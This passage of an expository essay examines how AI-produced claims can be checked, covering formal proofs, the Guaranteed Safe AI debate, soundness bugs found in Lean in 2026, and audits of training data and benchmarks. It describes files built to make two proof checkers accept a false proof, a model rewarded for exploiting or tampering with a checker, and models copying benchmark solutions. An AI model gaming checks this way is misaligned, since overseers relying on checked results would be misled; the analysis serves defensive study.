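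Later research also supports some of the results. The seventh chapter concerns the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid in n dimensions nearest to a given target. Its result is that, under certain assumptions about computational difficulty, no fast algorithm can always come within a factor of n<sup>1/400</sup> of the shortest distance. A later paper by Song raises this factor to nearly n<sup>1/8</sup>. If that proof is correct and uses the same assumptions, OpenAI's weaker result follows from it.

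The fourth chapter has narrower support. OpenAI's model found an infinite family of examples that refutes a conjecture of Alain Connes about infinite groups. Zhou, working separately but with help from another OpenAI model, found one pair of groups that also refutes it. Zhou's result confirms that the conjecture is false, but not that the infinite family exists.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that about ten thousand agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and that formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17. The proof concerns a fluid driven by a smooth outside force. It doesn't address the version without such a force, which is what most people mean by "the Navier–Stokes problem". In late September, long after Lean's kernel had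 checked the proof, mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report, partly to compare the Lean statement with the mathematical claim.

### Reasoning in ordinary language

To check a language model's prose with logic, a system has to translate each step and the facts it relies on into a formal language, then test whether the step follows. Suppose a model writes, "The last train leaves at 10:00 and the concert ends at 10:30, so Maria can't take the train home after the concert." The system might translate the first two claims as "T = 10:00" and "C = 10:30" and the conclusion as "Maria does not catch the last train".

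A proof checker would reject this step, although most people would accept it. The argument leaves out that Maria stays until the end, that the train and the concert run on schedule, and that nobody can board a train after it has left. A useful translator has to supply such premises, or the checker will reject good reasoning. But a translator that may add any premise can make every argument valid, including bad ones, for instance by adding "if the stated facts are true, then the conclusion is true". The checker cannot determine which premises the writer would have agreed to.

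Mathematical prose is easier to translate because its terms have fixed definitions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a system Alexeev built in which ChatGPT explains a written proof and Aristotle turns the explanation into Lean. It formalized solutions to about ten Erdős problems with very little human help. They also mention work on recording how the steps of a written proof depend on each other, so that the Lean version keeps the structure of the original argument.

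Even in mathematics, translations into formal statements are often wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that when models translated problems for a benchmark in 2025, an automatic comparison with the originals rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted as well formed. Experts then found more errors among the rest.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how well language models detect such errors. They assembled 92 problems, mostly from places where people had already reported or corrected faults, and asked about six possible kinds of error in each. GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. For every 100 errors in such a set, it would raise about 380 alarms and still miss 9 errors. Such a model is useful for deciding what an expert should read first, but far too unreliable to replace the expert. The test covered the translation of statements,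 not whole arguments, and newer models may do better.

A system can also skip the translation and ask one or more other language models to judge the prose directly. In a study cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, nine model judges made the same mistakes so often that they were worth only about two independent ones. In controlled trials, human reviewers found only between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts. The review of agent swarms therefore recommends having experts check a random sample of the results that AI reviewers accept, and publishing the error rate.

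### Claims about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. In this proposal, a world model describes mathematically what would happen after each possible action, and a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then checks that, according to the world model, the system's actions meet the specification. For example, an AI controlling a power grid might have to prove that its next instruction will not overheat any cable.

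Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that mathematical proofs are about symbols, while the guarantees people want are about physical events. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but this didn't guarantee a successful landing, or even that the computer running the software wouldn't short-circuit. He cites an analysis that attributed about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, which implies that perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

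Biology shows the problem more clearly because its models are much less complete. Dickson considers a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that it will never make anything harmful. He thinks that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect someone requires simulating the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model of the body would need data about the body's starting state. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

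In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a similar objection more briefly. He maintains a widely used tool for testing software and says he likes formal verification. But he thinks a world model only moves the problem, because the developers must then convince everyone that the model matches the world well enough. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

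Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, speaking only for herself. She accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact as long as it errs on the side of caution. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature, and that may be all a safety proof needs. A cautious model also doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions.

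She applies the same idea to viruses. She argues that we could show a virus cannot infect people without simulating a body. We would check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair would let the virus in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would be safe to rely on.

This answers part of Dickson's objection by replacing an impossible simulation with a much smaller one, though Ammann acknowledges that her wider plan for biological defence, which builds on this test, is beyond current abilities. The test also doesn't prove that the DNA is harmless. Dickson points out that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which a test of whether a virus can enter cells would miss. Steve Omohundro, who proposed the DNA machines with Max Tegmark, says they meant only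 a machine that refuses any sequence not on an approved list. A program can easily enforce such a list, but biologists still have to decide what belongs on it.

The two sides also disagree about how strong a guarantee the proposal offers. Dickson thinks its supporters are promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that a safety specification can include probabilities, and Ammann gives the example of a proof that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding a limit. That bound is more than a rough estimate because it follows necessarily from the model, but if the model's probabilities are wrong, the true risk could be well above 1%.

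The proof establishes only that the system is safe if the model is right. Ammann would therefore add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup system if they differ. One commenter on her post objected that monitoring would be pointless if we had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but this one depends on the model, and a monitor can provide evidence about whether the model is right. Monitoring helps only if the mismatch shows up early enough for the backup to prevent the harm.

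The remaining disagreement is mostly about which systems can be modeled well, and how soon. Ammann doesn't think the approach is suited to chatbots, or to problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. She expects it to work for electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well, and expects AI to help people write models faster. Dickson thinks AI won't help enough with the models until it is far more capable than human experts, which would be too late. The commenter asked for a demonstration project instead of more papers. A working system for one real power grid would be better evidence for Ammann's position than any general argument, though it would not show that the method works for viruses.

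Even with a good model, the owner of a machine has to know that the proof applies to that particular machine. Dickson notes that the machine's wiring may differ from the design in the proof or contain a backdoor. Dickson adds that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the system at the other end. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system and reveal any later change. She agrees that these methods work only if people can trust the hardware that runs them.

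## What the proof checker itself rests on

Proof checkers are programs and can have bugs. In 2026, people working with AI models found several faults that let Lean and Rocq accept proofs of false statements. Developers fixed the Lean faults described below, but anyone who uses a checked proof now has reason to ask what else its reliability depends on.

### Why the kernel is small

Because only the kernel checks the steps of a proof, a mistake in the rest of the proof assistant shouldn't let a false theorem through. This requires the other code to write out every proof in full, in a format simple enough for a separate program to check. That program must be short enough for a sceptic to read or rewrite from scratch. Henk Barendregt named this requirement the de Bruijn criterion, after Nicolaas de Bruijn, whose Automath project pioneered computer-checked mathematics in the late 1960s.

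HOL Light, another proof assistant, has a kernel of about 500 lines. Lean's is much longer because it does more itself, including handling inductive types, which are definitions that list the ways to build something. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the result of adding 1 to another natural number. The kernel derives a principle of induction and rules for calculation from such a definition, and a mistake in this step can let it accept a proof of a contradiction.

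A fault in a kernel is different from a fault in the rules it enforces. The small system with the axiom "0 is even" and a rule that permits a step from n to n + 2 is sound, but a programmer could write a checker for it that accidentally fails to check any line starting with a space. A file could then contain the line " 3 is even", and "5 is even" would follow by the rule. The rules would still be sound, and correcting the program would solve the problem.

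Because an inconsistent system proves every statement, people who test a kernel look for a proof of False, a statement that is false by definition.

### What users trust besides the kernel

Anyone who accepts a Lean theorem also accepts the axioms its proof depends on. Lean has three standard axioms, and a file can add more. Rute (2025), writing on Lean's discussion forum, doesn't rule out extra axioms but warns that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

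A compiler has to turn the kernel's code into processor instructions. The official kernel also depends on Lean's runtime, which manages memory and performs basic operations, and can use the GMP library for arithmetic on very large integers. Lean now requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer because bugs in earlier versions could occasionally make Lean accept something false. All of this runs on an operating system and hardware, which could in principle make a check unreliable even if Lean's own code were perfect.

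Some proofs rely on the runtime much more heavily. The native_decide command lets a user run a long calculation as compiled code and accept the answer without having the kernel repeat it. In a reply to a post by regehr (2026), a Lean user describes getting a proof of this kind from the AI tool Codex, and adds that they don't yet trust the runtime that much. They have some reason for caution, since someone who attacked a program that had been proved correct in Lean found a memory error in the runtime, as well as a bug in a part of the program that had no specification.

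The display can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of a nonsensical proof next to the blue ticks that normally indicate success. The security company found the underlying fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The compiled version of a function that extracts part of a string didn't match the function's definition in Lean's logic. Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault.

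A Lean file can also contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and these can change what the notation means. Lean's developers therefore recommend a tool called Comparator for checking proofs from strangers. The user writes the statement in one file, and the stranger supplies the proof in another. Comparator processes the stranger's file in a sandbox, which limits what the file's code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the finished proof as data. It then compares the statement in the exported proof with the user's and runs the data through the kernel again, without running the stranger's code. Lean's documentation describes an option to also check the proof with nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. The user still has to make sure that the statement was translated correctly into Lean.

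### The faults of 2026

In March 2026, a search using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq. The run of Lean faults began that summer. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator.

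Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's file contained no "sorry" placeholders, and Lean accepted it.

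The file exploited a bug in the kernel. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explained the bug in a postmortem, which the forum user skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When one inductive type appears inside the definition of another, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type. Some parts of the original disappeared during this step, so the kernel never checked them, and an invalid expression in those parts could lead to a proof of False. Ordinary Lean code could not exploit the bug because another part of Lean catches the invalid expression first, so Kumar's file had to send its definition straight to the kernel.

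On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix ready within an hour and released it the same day in version 4.32.2. This bug was more serious than the previous one because, according to Lean's release notes, Comparator did not protect against it.

Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, contained both of these fixes and ten related changes. Lean's notes describe three of the ten as fixes for further soundness faults, one of which also affected Comparator. The other seven dealt with one possible fault and some harmless ones, or added precautions.

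On 14 September, Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models. One involved the kernel's stored record of which expressions it had found to be equal, which made some results depend on the order of earlier checks. In another, the kernel treated an undetermined result as a negative one and skipped a safeguard. The third was in the runtime, where a counter could overflow on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory and corrupt the kernel's data. According to Lean's notes, all three need deliberately constructed input. They matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but not to those who only check their own code.

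De Moura describes the Collatz bug as a mistake in the implementation, not in the theory behind Lean. The other bugs seem to be implementation mistakes too, since the developers fixed them by correcting code without dropping any of Lean's axioms.

### Two checkers and one in a million

An obvious defence is to use a second checker. Suppose each of two checkers accepts a given invalid proof with probability 1 in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the probability that both accept it is

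1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

If the two checkers' failures are not independent, the first checker's failure probability must be multiplied by the probability that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. If the second checker is a copy of the first, that probability is 1, so the combined risk is still 1 in 1,000. If the second fails in a tenth of the cases where the first fails, the combined risk is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times what it would be if the failures were independent.

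The Collatz file shows how the assumption can fail. According to the postmortem that skybrian quotes, the file also passed a week-old version of nanoda. That version checked the expression that the official kernel ignored, but it had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had already reported. The file put an expression that the old nanoda would wrongly accept in the place that the official kernel didn't check.

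The two bugs had different causes, but the failures were not independent, because the proof was designed to trigger both. A figure such as 1 in 1,000 might describe how often a checker misses accidental mistakes. Someone who wants to deceive the checkers can search for the exceptions and needs only one. If one file can exploit a bug in each checker, both will accept it every time.

How the file came to exploit both bugs is unclear. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that both bugs were discovered in the same month because models had recently become good enough to find them. If so, more pairs of bugs may turn up together, even in programs that share no code.

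Checkers can also fail together without any such design. Lean4Lean, a checker written in Lean by Mario Carneiro, had the Collatz bug too, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. Nanoda, which has its own code, rejected the exploits based on the first of the three faults fixed in September but accepted a false proof based on the second.

The website Lean Kernel Arena compares checkers on a shared set of test proofs. One round had 36 entries, including checkers written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. The official kernel from Lean 4.35.0 rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones, but six other entries accepted the same invalid proof. Two of the six are versions of a checker called metalean, and two more, nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran, are probably related to each other. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* lists a checker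 that started as a modified copy of nanoda, so running both provides less assurance than running two independent checkers. A perfect score is also limited evidence, since the tests cover only the kinds of fault someone has already thought of.

Still, a second check takes little computation. The official kernel took about 34 minutes of computing time to check mathlib, Lean's main library, while the fastest entry took about one minute. Replaying proofs also limits the damage after a bug is found, because people can run old proofs through the corrected kernel and see which still pass.

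### Checkers that come with a proof

A more ambitious defence is to prove that the checker is correct. Candle is a version of HOL Light that Kumar and others verified in a different proof assistant, HOL4. They proved that every theorem Candle accepts is true according to the standard interpretation of its logic. They used CakeML, a compiler with its own proof of correctness, so the result applies to the machine code that the processor runs and an ordinary compiler bug can't undermine it. Users still have to trust HOL4 and the formal description of the processor. Candle can't check Lean proofs directly because its logic is simpler than Lean's.

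Carneiro is trying to do something similar for Lean by writing a proof in Lean that the checker Lean4Lean is correct. The proof is unfinished, and one of the main gaps concerns nested inductive types, the feature behind the Collatz bug. This is how Lean4Lean could contain the bug despite being partly verified.

Breitner has tried to avoid the difficulty of checking inductive types directly. His checker, lean-inductive-models, translates them into simpler definitions and checks those. It rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent built using the fault in the kernel's record of equal expressions.

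### Has trust only moved?

De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. He adds that users need up-to-date versions of both. He had presented the small kernel and independent checking as strengths of Lean before, for example in *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a January talk to Lean users. A June talk by Lean's developers made the same case, arguing that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone. On this view, the summer's discoveries were a success for open testing, because outsiders could study the code, attack it and report what they found, and each fix made the kernel less likely to accept a false proof.

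Sceptics reply that users have merely moved their trust from the proof to the kernel, and then to a growing collection of kernels, sandboxes and other tools. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson, who co-created the proof assistant Isabelle, points out that Isabelle and many other systems have had soundness bugs too, but he objects to how much Lean puts in its kernel. HOL Light and Isabelle handle inductive types with code outside the kernel, and that code has to derive each new definition from simpler principles. A mistake in it normally makes a definition fail instead of making the system inconsistent.

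If developers reward a model during training whenever Lean accepts its proof, they also reward it for exploiting a bug in Lean. A model might find it easier to tamper with the copy of the checker that the user downloads, in which case a second kernel downloaded from the same place would not help.

As sceptics say, machine checking moves trust from the proof to the checker's kernel, but the kernel is easier to examine because it is much shorter than the proofs it checks and people only have to examine it once per version. The soundness bugs found in Lean matter little to a mathematician who uses it to catch honest mistakes, since exploiting them took deliberate effort. They matter much more to someone who accepts proofs from a capable AI system without reading them. Version 4.33.0 fixed several soundness bugs and version 4.34.0 closed three more ways to prove False just a month later, so it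 would be rash to assume that none are left.

### Where the checking stops

A proof checker also needs to be checked. HOL4 checked the proof that Candle is correct, but HOL4 is itself a program that depends on a kernel, a compiler and a computer. Nobody has a complete chain of proofs for Lean from the text on the screen down to the hardware, and even that chain would rely on an unproved description of how the hardware behaves.

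In practice, people stop when the remaining risk is too small to justify another check. For a routine lemma by a trusted colleague, one run of Lean is usually enough. For an important proof from an untrusted AI system, a user could replay it with current versions of several unrelated kernels, repeat this on a different kind of computer, and have an expert read the statement and definitions. The user might also inspect any part of the file that sends definitions straight to the kernel, which is unusual enough to attract attention.

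This regress is separate from the second incompleteness theorem. If Lean is consistent, it cannot prove that its own rules never lead to a contradiction, but the theorem doesn't prevent a proof in Lean that a particular program applies those rules correctly. The proof about Candle faces the same limit, so it assumes that a model of set theory exists, which HOL4 cannot prove. More checkers reduce the risk of a programming error, but they all apply the same rules, so they would all accept a contradiction that followed from those rules. A proof that Lean's rules are consistent would not have stopped the Collatz file, because the kernel was not following them.

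## What it would take to know that a training corpus is accurate

A proof checker would not catch the misprinted limit for the invented drug, because the mistake is in the data. No theorem rules out reading the whole training corpus and correcting every false statement, but a corpus can be far too large for people to read, and expert reviewers miss many errors even in collections of a few hundred questions.

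### Several things called quality

Developers often say that they train on high-quality data. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026), a survey of ways to improve training data, finds no agreed definition of "high-quality". Nearly all researchers mean something like correctness or cleanness, but some also count diversity as part of quality, while others measure it separately. People use "quality" to mean at least five things, which the invented drug can illustrate.

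| Meaning | What might be wrong with the data about the drug |
|---|---|
| True statements | A page gives the limit as 5 milligrams per kilogram instead of 0.5 |
| Correct labels | A person who compares two example answers marks the dangerous one as better |
| Coverage | No page mentions that patients with kidney disease need less |
| Freshness | Every page gives a limit that the manufacturer has since lowered |
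| Usefulness for training | A page consists of menus and advertisements, so a model learns little from it |

A training corpus is accurate if its statements are true and its labels are correct. An accurate corpus can still produce a dangerous model. If every page about a drug is true but none mentions kidney disease, the model may recommend the ordinary dose to a patient whose kidney disease makes that dose unsafe. A model can also learn grammar and medical vocabulary from a well-written page that gives the wrong dose limit, so an inaccurate corpus can be useful.

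### What filters measure

Much of the text in training corpora comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers clean and select the pages with a series of programs called a pipeline. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) describes one that extracts the main text of each page, removes duplicates, and then uses a classifier to keep pages that look informative or educational.

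Gowtham and colleagues counted data as good if it raised test scores. They compared several versions of each step by training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of the output and averaging its scores on nine multiple-choice benchmarks. The best of four classifiers, which ranks pages by how well they match benchmark tasks, gave an average of 53.8%, compared with 51.4% for the next best. The researchers acknowledge that the pipeline "does not verify factual correctness of retained documents" and that misinformation may remain.

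Benchmark scores give some indirect evidence of accuracy. MMLU, one of the nine, covers 57 subjects, so a model would probably score lower if most of its corpus gave the wrong number of chambers in the heart. But a wrong dose limit for a rare drug won't affect the score unless the benchmark includes a question about that drug. If a page with the wrong limit is clear and reads like a textbook, the classifier may even score it higher than a badly written page with the right limit.

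### What "accurate" would mean

"Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street" is false as a statement about a real detective but correct about Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, and few developers would want to remove it. Quotation causes a similar difficulty. "The minister said that the dam was safe" can be true even if the dam was about to collapse.

Other statements were once true but are now out of date. A page from 1999 that puts the world's population at six billion was right at the time, but a model that learns the figure without the date will give a wrong answer today. Experts also sometimes disagree. If two carefully written textbooks contradict each other about whether a treatment works, at least one is wrong, but nobody may yet be able to tell which.

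We could call a document accurate if everything its author seriously asserts was true when they wrote it. This definition handles the novel, the quotation and the old population figure. But to apply it, a checker has to work out who is speaking, whether they are serious, and when they wrote the text, and many web pages are undated. The definition also doesn't settle the dispute between the textbooks.

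A reported error rate also depends on the unit being counted. If every page contains 100 statements and one of them is false, the error rate is 1% for statements but 100% for pages.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets a legal standard of this kind. It requires the data for training, validating and testing high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors" and complete for the system's intended purpose. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

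The phrase "to the best extent possible" means a developer doesn't have to show that a data set is free of errors. The reference to purpose also helps with some hard cases. A novel is reasonable to include in the corpus of a general chatbot, but an invented poison in a detective story would be an error in the data for a system that recommends doses.

### Reading all of it

Suppose a corpus has 15 trillion tokens. At 0.75 words per token, that is 11.25 trillion words. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need 45 billion minutes, or 750 million hours. With 2,000 working hours in a year, this comes to

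750,000,000 / 2,000 = 375,000 working years

to read the corpus once. The first training stage of Olmo 3, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens, would take about 147,500 working years.

Checking a statement also takes much longer than reading it. If the corpus makes one factual claim every 25 words, it contains 450 billion claims. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 37.5 million working years. Many claims are repeated, so an organised team could save a great deal of work, but it would first have to recognise which sentences make the same claim.

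### Reading a sample

A random sample is much cheaper. Suppose a fraction p of the documents contain an error. A randomly chosen document has no error with probability 1 − p, so the probability that n of them all have none is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if reviewers check n random documents and find no errors, they can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/n. After 3,000 clean documents, for example, the bound is 0.1%. The bound is the same whether the corpus has a million documents or ten billion.

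In a corpus of ten billion documents, however, an error rate of 0.1% means ten million documents with errors. The bound is also an average over the whole corpus. If the errors are mostly on medical pages, the rate there could be much higher than 0.1%, and the reviewers would need a separate sample of medical pages to measure it.

No small sample can show that a corpus is completely clean. If exactly one document contains an error, the chance of finding it equals the share of the corpus that people read. They would have to read 95% of the documents to have a 95% chance of finding it.

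Rare errors can still matter. Suppose only five pages in the ten billion mention the invented drug, and all five copy the same misprint. A random sample of 3,000 documents would have about a 1.5 in a million chance of including one of them. Yet the model has no other source for the drug's limit.

The 3/n rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error they read. If they notice only a fraction s, the bound becomes 3/(sn). Mixing documents with known errors into the sample gives an estimate of s. If reviewers caught 60% of these errors and found no others in 3,000 documents, the bound would rise from 0.1% to about 0.17%. This correction may be too small, because errors invented for a test may be easier to spot than errors that a document's own author missed.

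### An automated judge

A language model can read much faster than people, so developers could use one to check every document. Suppose that 1% of documents are false, and that the model flags 95% of the false ones (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the true ones (its specificity). Out of 10,000 documents, it would on average flag 95 of the 100 false ones and 495 of the 9,900 true ones.

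| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False documents | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| True documents | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged documents, about 16%, are false. There are 99 times as many true documents as false ones, so even with a small rate of false alarms, most flagged documents are true.

A developer might still find this judge useful. Deleting everything it flags would reduce the share of false documents from 1% to about 0.05%, but would also remove 5% of the true ones. A developer with plenty of text could easily accept that loss. However, if the corpus started with ten billion documents, about five million false ones would remain, and nobody would know which they were.

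The calculation assumes that we know how accurate the judge is. Measuring this requires a set of documents that people have already checked, and the result may not apply to documents on other subjects.

A judge that learned from similar data may also share the errors it is supposed to find. If the misprinted limit of 5 milligrams per kilogram was common in its training corpus, it would pass pages with the misprint and flag pages with the correct limit. Deleting the flagged pages would then remove the correct limit from the corpus, even if the judge was right about 95% of documents overall.

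Adding judges helps little if they tend to make the same mistakes, as the nine model judges mentioned earlier do. A judge that looks up each claim in reliable outside sources would depend less on what it learned in training. It would do better on drug doses, which official documents record, than on claims whose only sources are other web pages.

### Audits of web corpora

*Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes a search engine for training data and notes that earlier audits relied on samples. One from 2021 covered about 1% of the files in a Common Crawl release, and one from 2025 covered a million web pages. These audits mostly looked for hate speech, sexual content and other harmful material rather than checking whether statements were true.

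Altemir Marinas and colleagues indexed about 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from a filtered version of the web corpus FineWeb-2. The German part took nearly eight hours to process. Most searches then took less than a second, although those that allowed for misspellings averaged about 3.5 seconds in the German part. Anyone who knew of a particular misprint could quickly find the pages that contain it.

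They also searched three of the 95 parts, chosen at random, of a separate collection that developers had filtered for educational content. One search was for the phrase "vaccines cause autism", a claim that extensive research has refuted. Of the top five pages with this wording, one asserted the claim and cited supposed evidence from Japan, three reported on court cases about it, and one posed the question and answered "No".

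This search shows that a false claim had survived the filter, but counting matches would greatly exaggerate how often that happened. Some matches also had nothing to do with the subject, as when a search for an insult returned the website of an investment company with a similar name. Someone has to read each page to find out what its author asserts. Even then, a search finds only the errors someone thought to look for. The misinformation searches used a list of phrases from ChatGPT, so they could easily miss a falsehood that wasn't on the list.

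For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Julia Kreutzer and colleagues had people read samples from 205 collections of web text in particular languages, taken from five large public data sets. At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text, and some were labeled with the wrong language. The worst problems were in languages with little text online, where few developers could have read the data themselves.

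*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and people then checked them. About half of the flagged labels they checked were wrong. The estimate is a lower bound because it leaves out errors that the algorithm didn't flag.

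### Errors in mathematics problems written by experts

A small collection that experts wrote and reviewed might contain far fewer errors. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians. It is a test, not a training corpus, but people should be able to check it much more thoroughly than web text because each problem has a definite answer and other mathematicians reviewed the problems before release.

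*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI later assumed an error rate of 10%, to be cautious, when it analyzed how many of the problems current models could solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right.

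Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final counts for the new version released on 12 June 2026. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The changes affected 147 problems, or 42% of the original set.

If the 2024 subsample had the same error rate later found in the whole set, the second reviewers noticed only about one error in eight. The comparison is rough, because Epoch added problems after 2024 and may have corrected some minor faults in 2026. Still, the early estimate was much too low, and the cautious figure of 10% was also too low. A larger sample would not have fixed the early estimate if the reviewers kept missing the same errors.

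### Errors in a coding benchmark

The faults in SWE-bench Pro arose differently. Each task comes from the history of a real software project. A model must add a feature to the project, and hidden tests are used to check whether the new code is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, after its own audit.

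OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review looked closely at the other 445 tasks, so both figures could be too low.

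Some faults make correct solutions fail. For example, a task might ask for an error message without specifying the wording, while the hidden test accepts only one wording. Other faults let bad solutions pass because the tests don't cover the whole feature. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The engineers and the agents also disagreed about how many tasks were broken.

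The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so the leading model must have passed some of the broken ones. Incomplete tests can explain some of those passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had also copied solutions from the projects' histories, which is a form of test leakage. We therefore can't tell from the score how many tasks the model really solved.

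The original programmers may have written the tests carefully. OpenAI points out that they wrote them to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues. The tests became faulty when someone reused them to judge every possible solution to a short written request. Similarly, a statement in training data may be accurate on the page where it first appeared but misleading after a developer separates it from its context.

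### The disputes over Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 questions, written by subject experts and meant to be at the frontier of human knowledge. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse checked the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using human experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

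The exam's makers then ran their own check on a health-focused subset and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's result, when one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed. So part of the disagreement between the two checks was about what counts as an error, and reading the same questions more carefully wouldn't settle that part.

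The organisers probably made matters worse by selecting questions that the leading models got wrong. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the models correctly answer 80% of the sound questions. The models will "fail" nearly all the questions with wrong official answers, since a correct reply doesn't match the official one. Out of 1,000 submissions, the selection keeps 190 sound questions and about 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Reviewers had little chance to remove the faulty questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

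This is also a reason not to apply these error rates to web text. Most statements on the web are much easier than an exam question, and nobody selected them for being statements that models disagreed with. But the same effect could arise in training data if a developer kept only the examples an earlier model got wrong.

A team at Alibaba later reviewed the whole exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had outside experts judge each question, answer and worked solution, and had several AI models attempt each question eight times. Alibaba's own experts then made the final decisions. They sorted the questions into three groups:

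- 668 that needed no change
- 1,143 that they revised and then approved
- 689 that remained uncertain

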